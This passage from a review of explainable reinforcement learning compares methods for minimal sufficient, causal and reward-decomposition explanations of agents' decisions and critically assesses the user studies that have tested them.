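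- The incremental method works through the steps in order while every feature of the later steps stays fixed. If freeing a feature leaves the current action unchanged, the later actions cannot change either, so each query needs only one copy of the network.
- The reversed method finds contrastive examples for each step and works backwards to check whether earlier steps allow them. It then computes the smallest set that includes a feature from each one.

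The team tested these methods on agents that moved through a 10-by-10 grid, where each state had eight features, and on agents for TurtleBot, a wheeled robot, where each state had nine. They used 931 grid runs and 647 TurtleBot runs, some of which were shortened versions of longer runs, and allowed three hours per step. The times and sizes below are averages over the runs that each method finished.

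| Goal | Method | Grid: seconds | Features | Finished | TurtleBot: seconds | Features | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal | One-shot | 304 | 33 | 98% | 1,084 | 6 | 91.2% |
| | Independent | 1 | 34 | 99.9% | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| | Incremental | 1 | 18 | 99.7% | 764 | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum | One-shot | 405 | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 | 27.1% |
| | Independent | 4 | 35 | 98.3% | 77 | 17 | 100% |
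| | Incremental | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% | 637 | 6 | 28.8% |
| | Reversed | 39 | 7 | 99.7% | 267 | 5 | 96.8% |

Only the reversed method both guaranteed a minimum set and finished most runs. In the grid results, the incremental method's subset-minimal sets averaged 18 features, compared with 7 for the reversed method's minimum sets.

On the grid, the one-shot method's largest minimum set had 32 features, while the reversed method's largest had 16, even though the reversed method finished nearly every run. Both methods guarantee a minimum, so they should find sets of the same size for the same run. The two programs may not have been solving exactly the same problem.

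In one eight-step grid run, the minimum set contained 5 of the 64 readings, some from the first step and one from the sixth. With these fixed, the agent took the same path whatever the other readings were. Such a set can also serve as a warning, because if it leaves out the obstacle sensors, the agent would have made the same moves whatever they detected.

Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score the influence of each feature. They took each method's highest-scoring features, as many as the minimum set contained, and checked whether those were sufficient. For single steps on the grid, LIME's features were sufficient 15% of the time and SHAP's 2%. On TurtleBot the figures were 20% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method exceeded about 2%. The test is strict, because one extra feature might have made a set sufficient, but it shows that the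 most influential features may not be enough to fix the action.

The networks in these experiments were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons on the grid and two layers of 32 for TurtleBot. Bassan and colleagues say the main task ahead is scaling to larger systems.

### Systems that never stop

Some systems run indefinitely, and an operator may want to know why something keeps happening or never happens. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) extend sufficient sets to such questions. They explain properties of the whole run, written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". A sufficient reason is a set of inputs at particular times such that every run matching the original on those inputs has the same property.

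The paper's example is a biased arbiter, a program that grants two users access to a resource but never grants access to user 2 once user 1 has made a request. Suppose both users make a request at every step, and user 2 never gets access. User 1's first request is a sufficient reason for this, and it is minimal, which in the paper means subset-minimal.

A minimal reason doesn't always exist. In the same system, user 1 gets access infinitely often because they make infinitely many requests. Any infinite set of those requests is sufficient, and removing one request leaves the set infinite, so there is always a smaller sufficient reason.

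Frenkel and Rutman Moshe solve this by allowing the reason to be a pattern in the inputs, such as "user 1 makes requests infinitely often". They look for the least restrictive pattern that guarantees the property, and prove that exactly one exists. It consists of all the input sequences for which the system has the property. This pattern fully describes when the property holds, but it is the same for every run with the property, so it doesn't show what was enough in a particular run.

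The link with contrastive examples is also weaker in Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's setting. For a neural network, a program can derive the minimal sufficient sets from the minimal contrastive examples, and vice versa. They prove only that every minimal change that removes the property must alter at least one input in each minimal reason. They attribute the difference to the system, which determines the possible runs in addition to the property being explained.

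Checking whether a given set of inputs is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, as hard as checking an ordinary temporal-logic property. Finding a minimal set may take far longer, with an upper bound that is triply exponential in the length of the property. Finding the least restrictive pattern takes singly exponential time. A prototype found such patterns in about 12 or 13 milliseconds for six small, hard-coded examples.

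### Minimal formulas for what a team of agents does

The robot's policy is a short logical formula: take the corridor if (ramp wet) or (battery low and parcel heavy). Each side of the "or" matches one of the two subset-minimal sets. Given cases in which something happens and cases in which it doesn't, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds a minimal formula of this kind that separates them.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses it to explain the behavior of teams whose members act independently and see only their own surroundings. The method answers one question at a time, such as "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?", rather than reducing a whole policy to a formula.

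The program simulates many episodes and draws a diagram of each, showing which tasks must have come before which. It marks the points where agents 2 and 4 complete task C and describes every point with yes-or-no features, such as whether the team has completed task A. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm then finds a minimal formula that separates the marked points from the rest, and a template turns the formula into a sentence. Because the agents share no clock, the order of some tasks is unknown, so the sentence says that task A "must" be complete but task B "may" need to be. For "why not" questions, the program compares the situation the user describes with successful cases to find what was missing.

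These formulas separate the points in the sampled episodes, but a new episode could break the pattern, so they don't guarantee the action the way a sufficient feature set does. Even "must" means only that the simulations contained no exception.

A minimal formula can also be too long for most operators to use. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 features, all uncertain, compared with 267 for a baseline that explained each agent separately and merged the results. The answers were shorter in a search-and-rescue task with nine agents, with 9 certain and 2 uncertain features, compared with 54 for the baseline.

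Boggess and colleagues ran two user studies with people recruited through university mailing lists. In the first, 20 participants used the diagrams, presented as tables and ordering rules, to answer questions about what the team would do. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 correctly, compared with 3.1 for flowcharts of the individual agents. They rated the diagrams higher for completeness but not significantly higher on the other six scales, including trustworthiness.

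The second study tested answers to "when", "why not" and "what next" questions. For each type, its 21 participants made significantly more correct predictions with the new method than with the baseline, a difference of more than two standard deviations. They also rated the new method higher on all seven scales, including trust, and took no longer to respond with it.

The study doesn't show that minimal explanations help, because Boggess and colleagues adapted the baseline from an earlier method that also uses Quine–McCluskey. The new explanations differed mainly by including cooperation between agents and uncertainty about the order of tasks, and Boggess and colleagues credit the uncertain conditions with much of the improvement. The study also measured trust with a rating and never asked participants to decide whether to follow an agent's advice.

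### Sufficient features and causes

A fact can be enough to guarantee an outcome without having caused it. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe repeat a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. Either throw would have been enough to break the bottle, so each is a minimal sufficient reason, but only Suzy's throw is the actual cause.

Nashed and colleagues base their explanations on computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of cause. A set of features is a weak cause of an action if changing it, perhaps together with some other features, would change the action, but changing only those other features would not. An actual cause is a weak cause with no smaller weak cause inside it. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of other features that have to change with it.

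In the robot's case, each of the three features is an actual cause by itself. The low battery qualifies because, if the ramp were dry, a full battery would change the action. One other feature has to change with it, so its responsibility is ½. Yet the low battery isn't sufficient, because with a dry ramp and a light parcel the robot would take the ramp. An actual cause only has to keep the action the same when the features chosen for the test change and all the others keep their real values, whereas a sufficient feature set has to keep it the same whatever values the features outside the set take.

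MeanRESP, the algorithm that Nashed and colleagues propose, measures responsibility more finely. To score a feature, it tries different changes to the other features and counts how often changing the scored feature as well then changes the action. In the published procedure, which stops at the smallest number of other changes that works, the wet ramp scores twice as high as the low battery or the heavy parcel. This is because the ramp can change the action if either of the other features changes, while the battery and parcel can do so only if the ramp is dry.

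The same approach can test parts of the decision problem other than the state. A program can change a reward or a transition probability, solve the problem again and check whether the action changes. Nashed and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that moves through a grid with four goals and breaks down if it goes too long without repairs. In one case, the robot turned left when it was two steps from a breakdown. The time left before failure had the highest responsibility for this action, at 0.85, followed by the robot's location at 0.68.

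In another case, the designer had given repairs a positive reward by mistake. The robot could collect that reward repeatedly, so it had no reason to go to the first goal. The first goal's reward had been a cause of the robot's move when repairs had a negative reward, but it no longer was. A sufficient feature set would not have revealed the mistake, because it treats the policy as given.

An exact search takes a lot of computation because the number of candidate causes doubles with each added variable. MeanRESP can instead sample the possible changes, in which case it never reports a false cause but may miss a real one. If a cause has a score of 0.1, the chance of missing it after 50 samples is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In one of two user studies, people preferred these causal explanations to those from existing methods, but this doesn't show that they understood the agent better.

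### Why "minimally complete" is not sufficient

Another kind of causal explanation traces an action's effects forward to its rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts with a graph that an expert draws by hand. The graph's nodes are variables, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. The method then uses the agent's experience during training to fit equations for the size of these effects.

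In their StarCraft II example, building supply depots increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. A complete explanation of the action includes the whole chain from its first effect to the rewards. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables that come just before the rewards, and the rewards.

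This rule shortens a chain rather than searching for the smallest set that meets a test. The result isn't sufficient in the sense of an MSE or MSX, because it doesn't show that the action has a higher value than another. Building barracks also leads to a larger army and then to the same two rewards, so naming those rewards cannot show why depots are better. When someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the system's answer is that depots are "more desirable" because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The system produces this answer by comparing the current number of depots, 1, with the number at which its model would choose barracks, 3, without comparing the values of the two actions.

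The explanation is also not a sufficient feature set, because the method doesn't check whether the agent would act the same way if the omitted variables changed. The equations describe how actions affect the game, not how the agent chooses among them. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the explanations therefore describe what makes an action worth taking in the game, not what led the agent to take it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph automatically for environments whose variables are already known, so an expert doesn't have to draw it, but it still doesn't test for sufficiency.

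The follow-up tries to represent the agent's choices with a small decision tree trained to imitate them. The conditions along a path through the tree guarantee the tree's output. In the StarCraft example, the path to building a depot tests the number of army units and the number of barracks. But the method then removes any condition that isn't in the action's causal chain, so the printed explanation mentions only the army units. If the number of barracks changes, even the tree might output a different action, and the tree only approximates the agent.

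## What students and advisors made of the first such explanations

Khan and colleagues showed MSEs from their course-advising system to undergraduate advisors and computer science students at the University of Waterloo, because a proof that a set of terms is sufficient does not show that people can use it. They reported the reactions in the 2009 paper.

### The advisors' comments

The advisors looked at explanations for several student records. They thought the explanations would help students with weak results by directing them to requirements they were likely to miss, and they expected grade-conscious students to appreciate the explanations too. They also thought they could use the model's probabilities, which came from past grades, to confirm or correct their impressions of which courses were easy or hard. This reverses Khan's aim of having experts check the model, and any error in the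 probabilities could then spread to the advisors' advice.

The advisors doubted that an online system could replace them. The model's rewards covered only two degree requirements, but advisors also consider a student's interests and career plans, the difficulty of a course, and stereotypes about subjects and professors. Khan and colleagues replied that they could add such preferences to the model, but that explaining the model's recommendations was a separate problem. They do not report how many advisors took part. They also do not report whether any advisor found a mistake in the model by reading an explanation, which would have been the most direct evidence that the explanations work for experts.

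### Three ratings from each of 37 students

The 37 students were volunteers, both undergraduates and graduates. Each saw five recommendations for five different student records, so at least four of the five concerned someone else's courses. The MSE method generated three of the explanations, and advisors provided the other two. (In slides for a 2010 talk, Poupart and colleagues describe those two as "similar to those offered by human advisors", so it is unclear whether advisors wrote the exact text.)

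With three generated explanations each, the students produced 111 ratings.

| Student's response to a generated explanation | Ratings | Share of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Understood it without any other information | 65 | 59% |
| Believed it was accurate | 84 | 76% |
| Wanted information beyond it | 77 | 69% |
| Said it added information that helped with the decision | 79 | 71% |
| Disagreed with the recommendation at first | 26 | 23% |
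| Disagreed at first, then changed their mind | 9 | 8% |

The first and third rows add up to more than 111, so in at least 31 cases a student understood the explanation and still wanted more. Presumably these students needed to know other things before choosing courses.

These figures are percentages of ratings, though Khan and colleagues sometimes describe them as percentages of students. One student's three ratings are not independent, because a student who generally trusts software may approve of all three explanations. The 79 "helpful" ratings could have come from as few as 27 students, and the nine changes of mind from as few as three. The margin of error on the 76% for accuracy would be about 8 percentage points if the ratings were independent, and about 14 if each student gave the same answer every time.

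Students changed their minds in 9 of the 26 cases (35%) where they initially disagreed, which is the closest the study comes to showing an effect on behaviour. Khan and colleagues do not say whether any students who initially agreed later disagreed. In most of the other 17 cases, the students still disagreed because of something the model left out, and the team concluded that no explanation could have persuaded them.

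That is probably true, but it need not count against the explanations. A student who wants to work in computer graphics, for example, has a good reason to overrule the system if she reads that its recommendation was based only on the number of courses and the areas they cover. *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* makes the related point that seeing what a recommendation is based on is especially important if the model does not represent the user's preferences accurately. By the same reasoning, some of the students who changed their minds may have been wrong to do so.

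### What else the students wanted to know

Students often asked for a comparison, especially when they preferred other courses to the recommended ones. In 2008, Khan and colleagues had set out to explain both why the system recommends an action and why it does not recommend another, but the MSE covers only the first. The team responded with the extension that shows the same terms for both choices. Some students also wanted to see the frequencies for other actions, which the program could easily show because it had already computed them to choose its templates.

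Others asked how the system had arrived at its probabilities, and a few wanted to know the sample size before judging its accuracy. Khan and colleagues attributed this interest in the technique to the audience being computer scientists. But sample size matters to any student, because even a large set of grade records may include few students who took a particular course after a particular set of earlier results. A 79% chance of completing six electives is much less convincing if it is based on the grades of a dozen people.

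The team attributed the 77 requests for more information mainly to the model. Students wanted recommendations that reflected their interests, career plans and preferred level of difficulty. A longer explanation from the same model could not have met those requests. Two of the four terms in such an explanation only give the chances of missing a requirement, which a reader can work out by subtraction. The 69% is therefore poor evidence that the explanations were too short. The study also could not show that they were the right length, because no student compared an MSE with a longer explanation of the same recommendation.

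A later study, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences (2018)*, looked directly at preferences about length. Its 82 participants read sample explanations of what an agent expected to happen. They preferred explanations that gave ample information, and ones that covered the agent's strategy instead of its next action. The researchers caution that the best next action was usually obvious in their simple test case, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The study also measured only preferences, and people may prefer a long explanation without understanding the agent any better.

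### Beside an advisor's explanation

The Waterloo students also said whether they preferred the generated explanation, the advisor's or both. Khan and colleagues report some results only as percentages, which can be converted to counts if all 37 students answered.

| | Both together | Advisor's alone | Generated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 21 (57%) | 12 (32%) | 4 (11%) |
| Most trustworthy | 17 (46%) | 14 (38%) | 6 (16%) |
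| Easiest to understand | 12 (32%) | 24 (65%) | 1 (3%) |

Students clearly favored the advisors' explanations over the generated ones only for ease of understanding. Khan and colleagues had expected this, because advisors write personally and use the vocabulary of the subject, while the templates have to work in any domain. On trustworthiness, 14 students chose only the advisor's explanation and six chose only the generated one. If those 20 students had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about one time in nine.

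The preference for having both kinds of explanation is harder to interpret. The generated explanations and the advisors' explanations were for different student records, so as the team describes the study, nobody saw two explanations of the same recommendation. The students had to imagine the combination, and did not have to read the extra text or decide what to do if the two explanations conflicted.

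Most students expected to use the system if it were available online alongside advisors: 86% at home while choosing courses, 89% before meeting an advisor and 70% after the meeting. Many of the other 30% thought checking it after the meeting would be redundant because the advisor's advice would already include its information. The team called these numbers "very encouraging", but they measure interest in a free tool that the students had not yet used for their own courses. The team did not follow up to see who used it or which courses they took.

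### A survey at another university

Dodson and colleagues doubted that the MSE would convince ordinary people. In 2011 they wrote that they did not want to publish a "token user study" of their own Kentucky system. According to Khan, they later compared the two kinds of explanation and found that users accepted the Kentucky system's explanations more readily. They had designed the system to increase acceptance, and the result doesn't show that users became better at judging the advice.

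The Kentucky team reported more of its findings in a 2014 manuscript, *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising* (Mattei, Dodson and colleagues). The team gave paper questionnaires to 65 students in introductory computer science courses and 130 in introductory psychology courses. The students evaluated the system's advice for two fictional students, one doing well and one struggling. In the computer science group, 24 of 44 said they would often or always use the recommendations, compared with 88 of 120 in the psychology group. The more technical students questioned how the team had built the model and whether it could capture their preferences. A sample of only computer science students, like the one at Waterloo, may therefore be more sceptical than students in general.

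The groups at the two universities made some of the same requests. About 40% of the computer science group and 50% of the psychology group wanted to explore "what if" scenarios, such as rearranging the proposed courses. Over half of those who answered the relevant questions raised matters such as workload and what the professor was like. Under 8% of the computer science group and nobody in the psychology group wanted more numbers.

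Mattei and colleagues also surveyed ten advisors, who gave the advice a median score of 4 out of 5 for correctness and 3 for clarity. Seven said they would rarely or never use the system or recommend it to students. One objection was that there was no need to "put a computer between two humans that need to communicate". Advisors sometimes gave radically different advice for the same fictional student, so it is hard to tell whether a recommendation is right, and hence whether a student was right to trust it.

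### What the Waterloo ratings show about trust

In the 2010 talk, Poupart and colleagues concluded from the Waterloo study that MSEs "are trustworthy". The ratings support the narrower claim that students usually believed the explanations. The students could not check a figure such as 79% themselves.

The study included no deliberately wrong recommendations. Each generated explanation supported the action the model ranked first, so a student who believed everything would have looked like an ideal user. Calibrated trust also requires doubting the system when it is wrong. The team could have tested this by altering some grade data to make a hard course look easy, then checking whether students noticed anything odd in the resulting explanations.

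There was also no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so some of the students who changed their minds might have done so after a little more thought, or on learning that a computer had worked out the recommendation. Even an empty explanation can affect people's opinions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Eiband and colleagues with a system that recommended healthy choices. Real explanations made the system seem more trustworthy, but so did "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but tell the reader nothing new.

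Shymanski and colleagues ran an experiment in which 189 people had to choose the best age for each of a series of imaginary people to start claiming US Social Security benefits. During practice, one group saw only the correct answers, a second also received placebic explanations, and a third received useful explanations of how the answers depended on each case. All three then took a test without help. The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group, but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. Compared with the group that had no explanations, the group with useful ones earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy, but the reduction in average error fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

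If people can be equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, the 79 "helpful" ratings at Waterloo cannot show that the content of the MSEs helped. The 65 reports of understanding have a similar weakness. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people given insufficient explanations overestimated their understanding, then rated it lower after a test.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people which change to the situation would make the agent choose differently, a test that would suit course advising. A student might have to say whether the system would still recommend the same two courses if they had failed an earlier course. Asking for the recommendation in the original situation would be pointless, since an MSE already includes it.

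### No test with caregivers

Neither the 2009 paper nor Khan's thesis reports a test of the handwashing explanations with caregivers, their intended readers. The team measured only the length of those explanations and the time needed to compute them.

We can infer little from the students' answers about how caregivers would have responded. A caregiver watching the person at the sink may see at once that a prompt is wrong, but a student may wait months to find out whether a course was a good choice. Students also saw percentages, while caregivers would have had to interpret discounted frequencies.

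## Whether reward components help people understand and predict an agent

The Waterloo students rated their explanations but weren't tested on what they had learned from them. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University ran such a test on reward components in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They asked 124 people to watch an agent play a strategy game, predict its moves and describe how it made decisions.

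### A tank with four targets

The agent controlled a tank in the middle of four quadrants, which contained forts, towns and sometimes other tanks. It had to attack one object at each decision. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when its own side suffered damage. Its reward had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly forts, and it learned a separate value for each.

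The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They divided the participants into four groups of about 31. One group saw only the game. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. A third saw reward bars, one for each component of each action's value, and the fourth saw both.

All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and their group's explanation, so an explanation could only help with later predictions. At the end of the two-hour session, they described the agent's method in writing. The researchers gave 100 points to a description that contained four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They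 added a few points for further insights and deducted a few for misconceptions.

Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points. Reward bars may still help without saliency maps, because the groups were so small that a gap of less than about 16 points would not have been significant. When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, the people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), by roughly 14 points. The benefit of saliency maps was smaller and not significant (p = 0.086).

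Most of the benefit of the reward bars may come from one idea, that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 participants who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars. Stating the idea earned a participant 25 points, so this difference would raise the average score of those with bars by about 10 points. The idea is correct and important, but some participants may have been repeating the tutorial, which had introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score.

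People who saw the bars also reported higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), with a moderate effect size of 0.54.

### A fault that a shorter explanation might hide

The agent's component values wrongly included large penalties for harming its own side, often even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. The penalties were left over from training, when the agent explored by attacking at random. Eight participants noticed this fault, which the researchers called "paranoia". All eight had seen reward bars, though most people who saw the bars did not mention it.

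These participants saw all 24 bars, which showed six components for each of four actions. The experiment did not use an MSX to shorten this display, although two of the researchers, Juozapaitis and Fern, had helped develop the MSX.

An MSX might well have hidden the fault. Suppose the penalty for harming friends is 60 for one attack and 58 for another. Both bars would be easy to see, but the RDX would contain a difference of only 2, which the MSX would probably omit. An error that affects both actions equally doesn't change the agent's choice, so leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to justify the action, but a designer checking the learned values needs to see it.

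### Better descriptions without better predictions

Reward bars did not clearly improve predictions. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and each group was the most accurate at some of them. At three decisions, the group with no explanation was the most accurate and the group with both explanations was the least accurate.

Anderson and colleagues think the group with both explanations had too much information. At one of these decisions, a participant with both explanations weighed the tank's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy they were, and chose the wrong target. A participant with no explanation picked the enemy with the lowest health and was right. But with four groups and 14 decisions, each group would come last three or four times by chance. The participants' ratings are better evidence of overload. People with both explanations felt more pressed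 for time than the separate effects of the bars and maps would predict.

The bars seemed to help people understand one counterintuitive habit of the agent. It ignored enemy tanks if it could attack another enemy, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. At all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, the two groups with bars predicted more accurately than the two groups without them. People with bars tended to reason that destroying a fort would earn more points, while many others expected the agent to defend the city. At two of the three decisions, though, no group did better than random guessing.

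Many people who had seen bars predicted the agent's action by imagining what the next set of bars would look like and inferring the action from that. The group that saw only bars mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants may have spent too much of their limited time on the bars. If so, a shorter explanation could help by leaving more time to look at the game.

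Dodge, Anderson and colleagues looked back on the experiment in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021). They concluded that reward bars had helped participants' predictions more than saliency maps had, but that results were highly inconsistent in every group. The experiment measured participants' understanding of the agent but not their trust in it.

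### Identifying an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could identify an agent's highest priority. They varied whether participants saw reward bars and which moments of the agent's behaviour they saw. Some participants saw a random sample of moments, and others saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks those where the agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected reward. Participants without bars watched short videos of these moments, while those with bars saw still images.

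In one study, 127 people assessed four agents that drove on a simulated motorway. In the other, 159 people assessed three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of reward components, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies, whichever moments people saw (p was between 0.014 and 0.018 for the motorway and below 0.001 for Pac-Man). Without bars, the HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped only in Pac-Man. Adding the summaries to the bars made no significant difference overall.

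Septon and colleagues thought the combination might still help when two priorities were close. They give success rates for two such cases: a driver that valued speed slightly more than changing lanes, and a Pac-Man agent that valued eating ghosts slightly more than eating ordinary pills.

| What participants saw | Speed over lane changes | Ghosts over ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
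| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments and reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments and reward bars | 55% | 31% |

Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Compared with guessing, no group did well on the Pac-Man question, even with bars. The motorway result looks better, but the margins of error for the two groups with bars overlap, so it is weak evidence for the combination.

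The study's main result is also less impressive than it looks because, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task suited the explanation. Participants had to rank reward components, and the bars showed each component's value. The link was even closer in Pac-Man. The maze contains far more ordinary pills than ghosts, so the reward weights alone did not determine what an agent preferred. The researchers instead worked out the correct answers from each agent's play and the same component values that the bars displayed. These agents learned with HRA, whose component values can include rewards that an agent will never collect. A participant could therefore give the expected answer by reading the bars correctly, even if the bars were misleading about the agent's behaviour.

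Participants did not seem to notice how much the bars helped them. In Pac-Man, people who saw the bars were much more accurate than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but the two groups reported about the same satisfaction with their explanations.

Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain from an action, but not what happens next. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, therefore combined them with a program called COViz. It shows seven steps of the agent's driving after its chosen action, and a red rectangle marks where the car would have gone if the agent had started with its second-best action. In two studies, people who saw both COViz and reward bars ranked the agents' preferences more accurately than people who saw only one. The combined display had bars for just two actions and three positive rewards,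 so even with the added outcomes, people had far fewer values to compare than in Anderson and colleagues' display.

Knowing an agent's priorities may not be enough to use it well. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports a study of altered game images that would have led an agent to act differently. The images helped participants understand the agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a given task. The reward-bar studies did not include such a choice.

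### How much of the reward to explain

Sanneman and Shah studied how to explain an agent's whole reward function instead of a single decision. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes their planned explanations, which included the full reward function, a subset of its features, reward decomposition, and abstractions that group related features. They also planned four measures of understanding.

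*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that reward functions with more features increased people's workload and reduced their understanding. Telling people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Abstractions supported people's understanding better than any other approach except telling them directly. When the reward was complex, abstractions also came with a lower workload, and people rated them more favourably.

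Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, described this trade-off mathematically. Let X be the features of a situation, Y its reward and Z the group that an abstraction puts it in. The information bottleneck method chooses groups to maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Each I is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about the other. The first term measures how much information the groups give about the reward, and the second measures how complex the groups are. A larger β produces simpler groups.

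Suppose a map has eight equally common kinds of square, worth 9, 10, 10, 11, 0, 1, 1 and 2 points. A separate label for each kind takes three bits. Describing the first four as "about 10" and the rest as "about 1" takes one bit, with an average error of half a point.

Sanneman and colleagues tested explanations like these in two tasks, one about navigating a grid and the other about collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, people had a higher workload when explanations were more complex, and they knew less about the reward's features when explanations lost more information about the reward. People's understanding of the behaviour that the reward would produce was related to the lost information only in the grid task, possibly because the colour task had more complicated pictures.

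In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) reports a statistical analysis that separated understanding which features the agent values, and how much, from understanding what it will do as a result. Anderson and colleagues' participants showed a similar split, since reward bars improved their descriptions of the agent more clearly than their predictions.

The results for abstractions support simpler explanations, but not necessarily minimal sufficient explanations (MSXs). An abstraction keeps an approximate version of the whole reward, whereas an MSX keeps some components exactly and drops the rest. People might find one kind of simplification much more useful than the other.

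### Giving people a method

After the tank experiment, the Oregon State team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no model of its own game. So they built one that chose actions by predicting future states. It played Tug of War, the StarCraft II game that Lin and colleagues used, and its explanations showed part of its search through possible moves. But participants still had to work out how to use the explanations.

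Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, gave participants a method based on a US Army debriefing procedure. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the participant then says what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what they would change. At the end, they review what they learned from all the decisions.

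In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested this procedure with 65 people who had played strategy games but had no background in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations of two decisions, which contained ten known errors in the agent's predictions. The explanations divided the agent's predictions into parts, much as reward bars do, and gave the probability of each of the game's eight possible endings.

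| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified an error | 18% | 12% |

All three differences in performance were significant. Khanna and colleagues say that people who used the procedure were about six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of errors found rose by a factor of about three.

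Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the errors. The procedure also required them to finish each row before moving to another, so part of the improvement may have come from more thorough searching rather than from the questions they answered. Still, the experiment shows that people can get much more out of an explanation when they have a method for using it. An explanation may perform badly in a user study because its readers don't know what to look for, not because it is too long or too short.

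Some of the errors would have been hard to find in a minimal explanation. In one case, the agent predicted an almost certain win if it bought one marine and an almost certain loss if it bought two. Nothing in the game could justify such a large difference, but people could notice the error only by comparing the predictions for several actions. A short list of reasons for the agent's preferred action could easily have left out one of those predictions.

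### The missing test of minimal against full explanations

To test minimality directly, researchers would show two groups the same decisions by the same agent, but give one group every reward component and the other only the MSX. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, or the equivalent one for the MSE.

The existing studies don't establish whether showing fewer reward-component bars helps people understand an agent. Septon and colleagues showed 15 bars for each moment in the motorway game but only four in Pac-Man, where the bars covered just the chosen action. The bars had a clearer effect in Pac-Man, but the games and agents also differed, so the shorter display may not be the reason.

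Two other experiments compared shorter and longer explanations more directly. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, set out to explain how an agent gets from its current state to its goal. Their ideal explanation is the smallest set E of state-action pairs that makes a person sufficiently likely to understand the route:

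min |E| such that P(reach the goal | E) > α

Here α is the level of understanding the person needs. That probability is hard to calculate, so the researchers look for states that are hard to bypass. Their program simulates a few random actions from a state and then lets the agent head for its goal. If the agent usually passes through the same state again, that state counts as important. The explanation includes important states that the person's own proposed route would miss, which Sakai and colleagues call key points.

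They compared explanations that gave all the key points with explanations that gave only the first. Only the ratings for succinctness differed significantly. Opinions varied more about the short version (variance 1.45, compared with 0.93), which suggests that it satisfied some people and left others wanting more. But key points are steps on a route, not reasons for preferring one action to another, and a rating doesn't show whether a person could follow the route.

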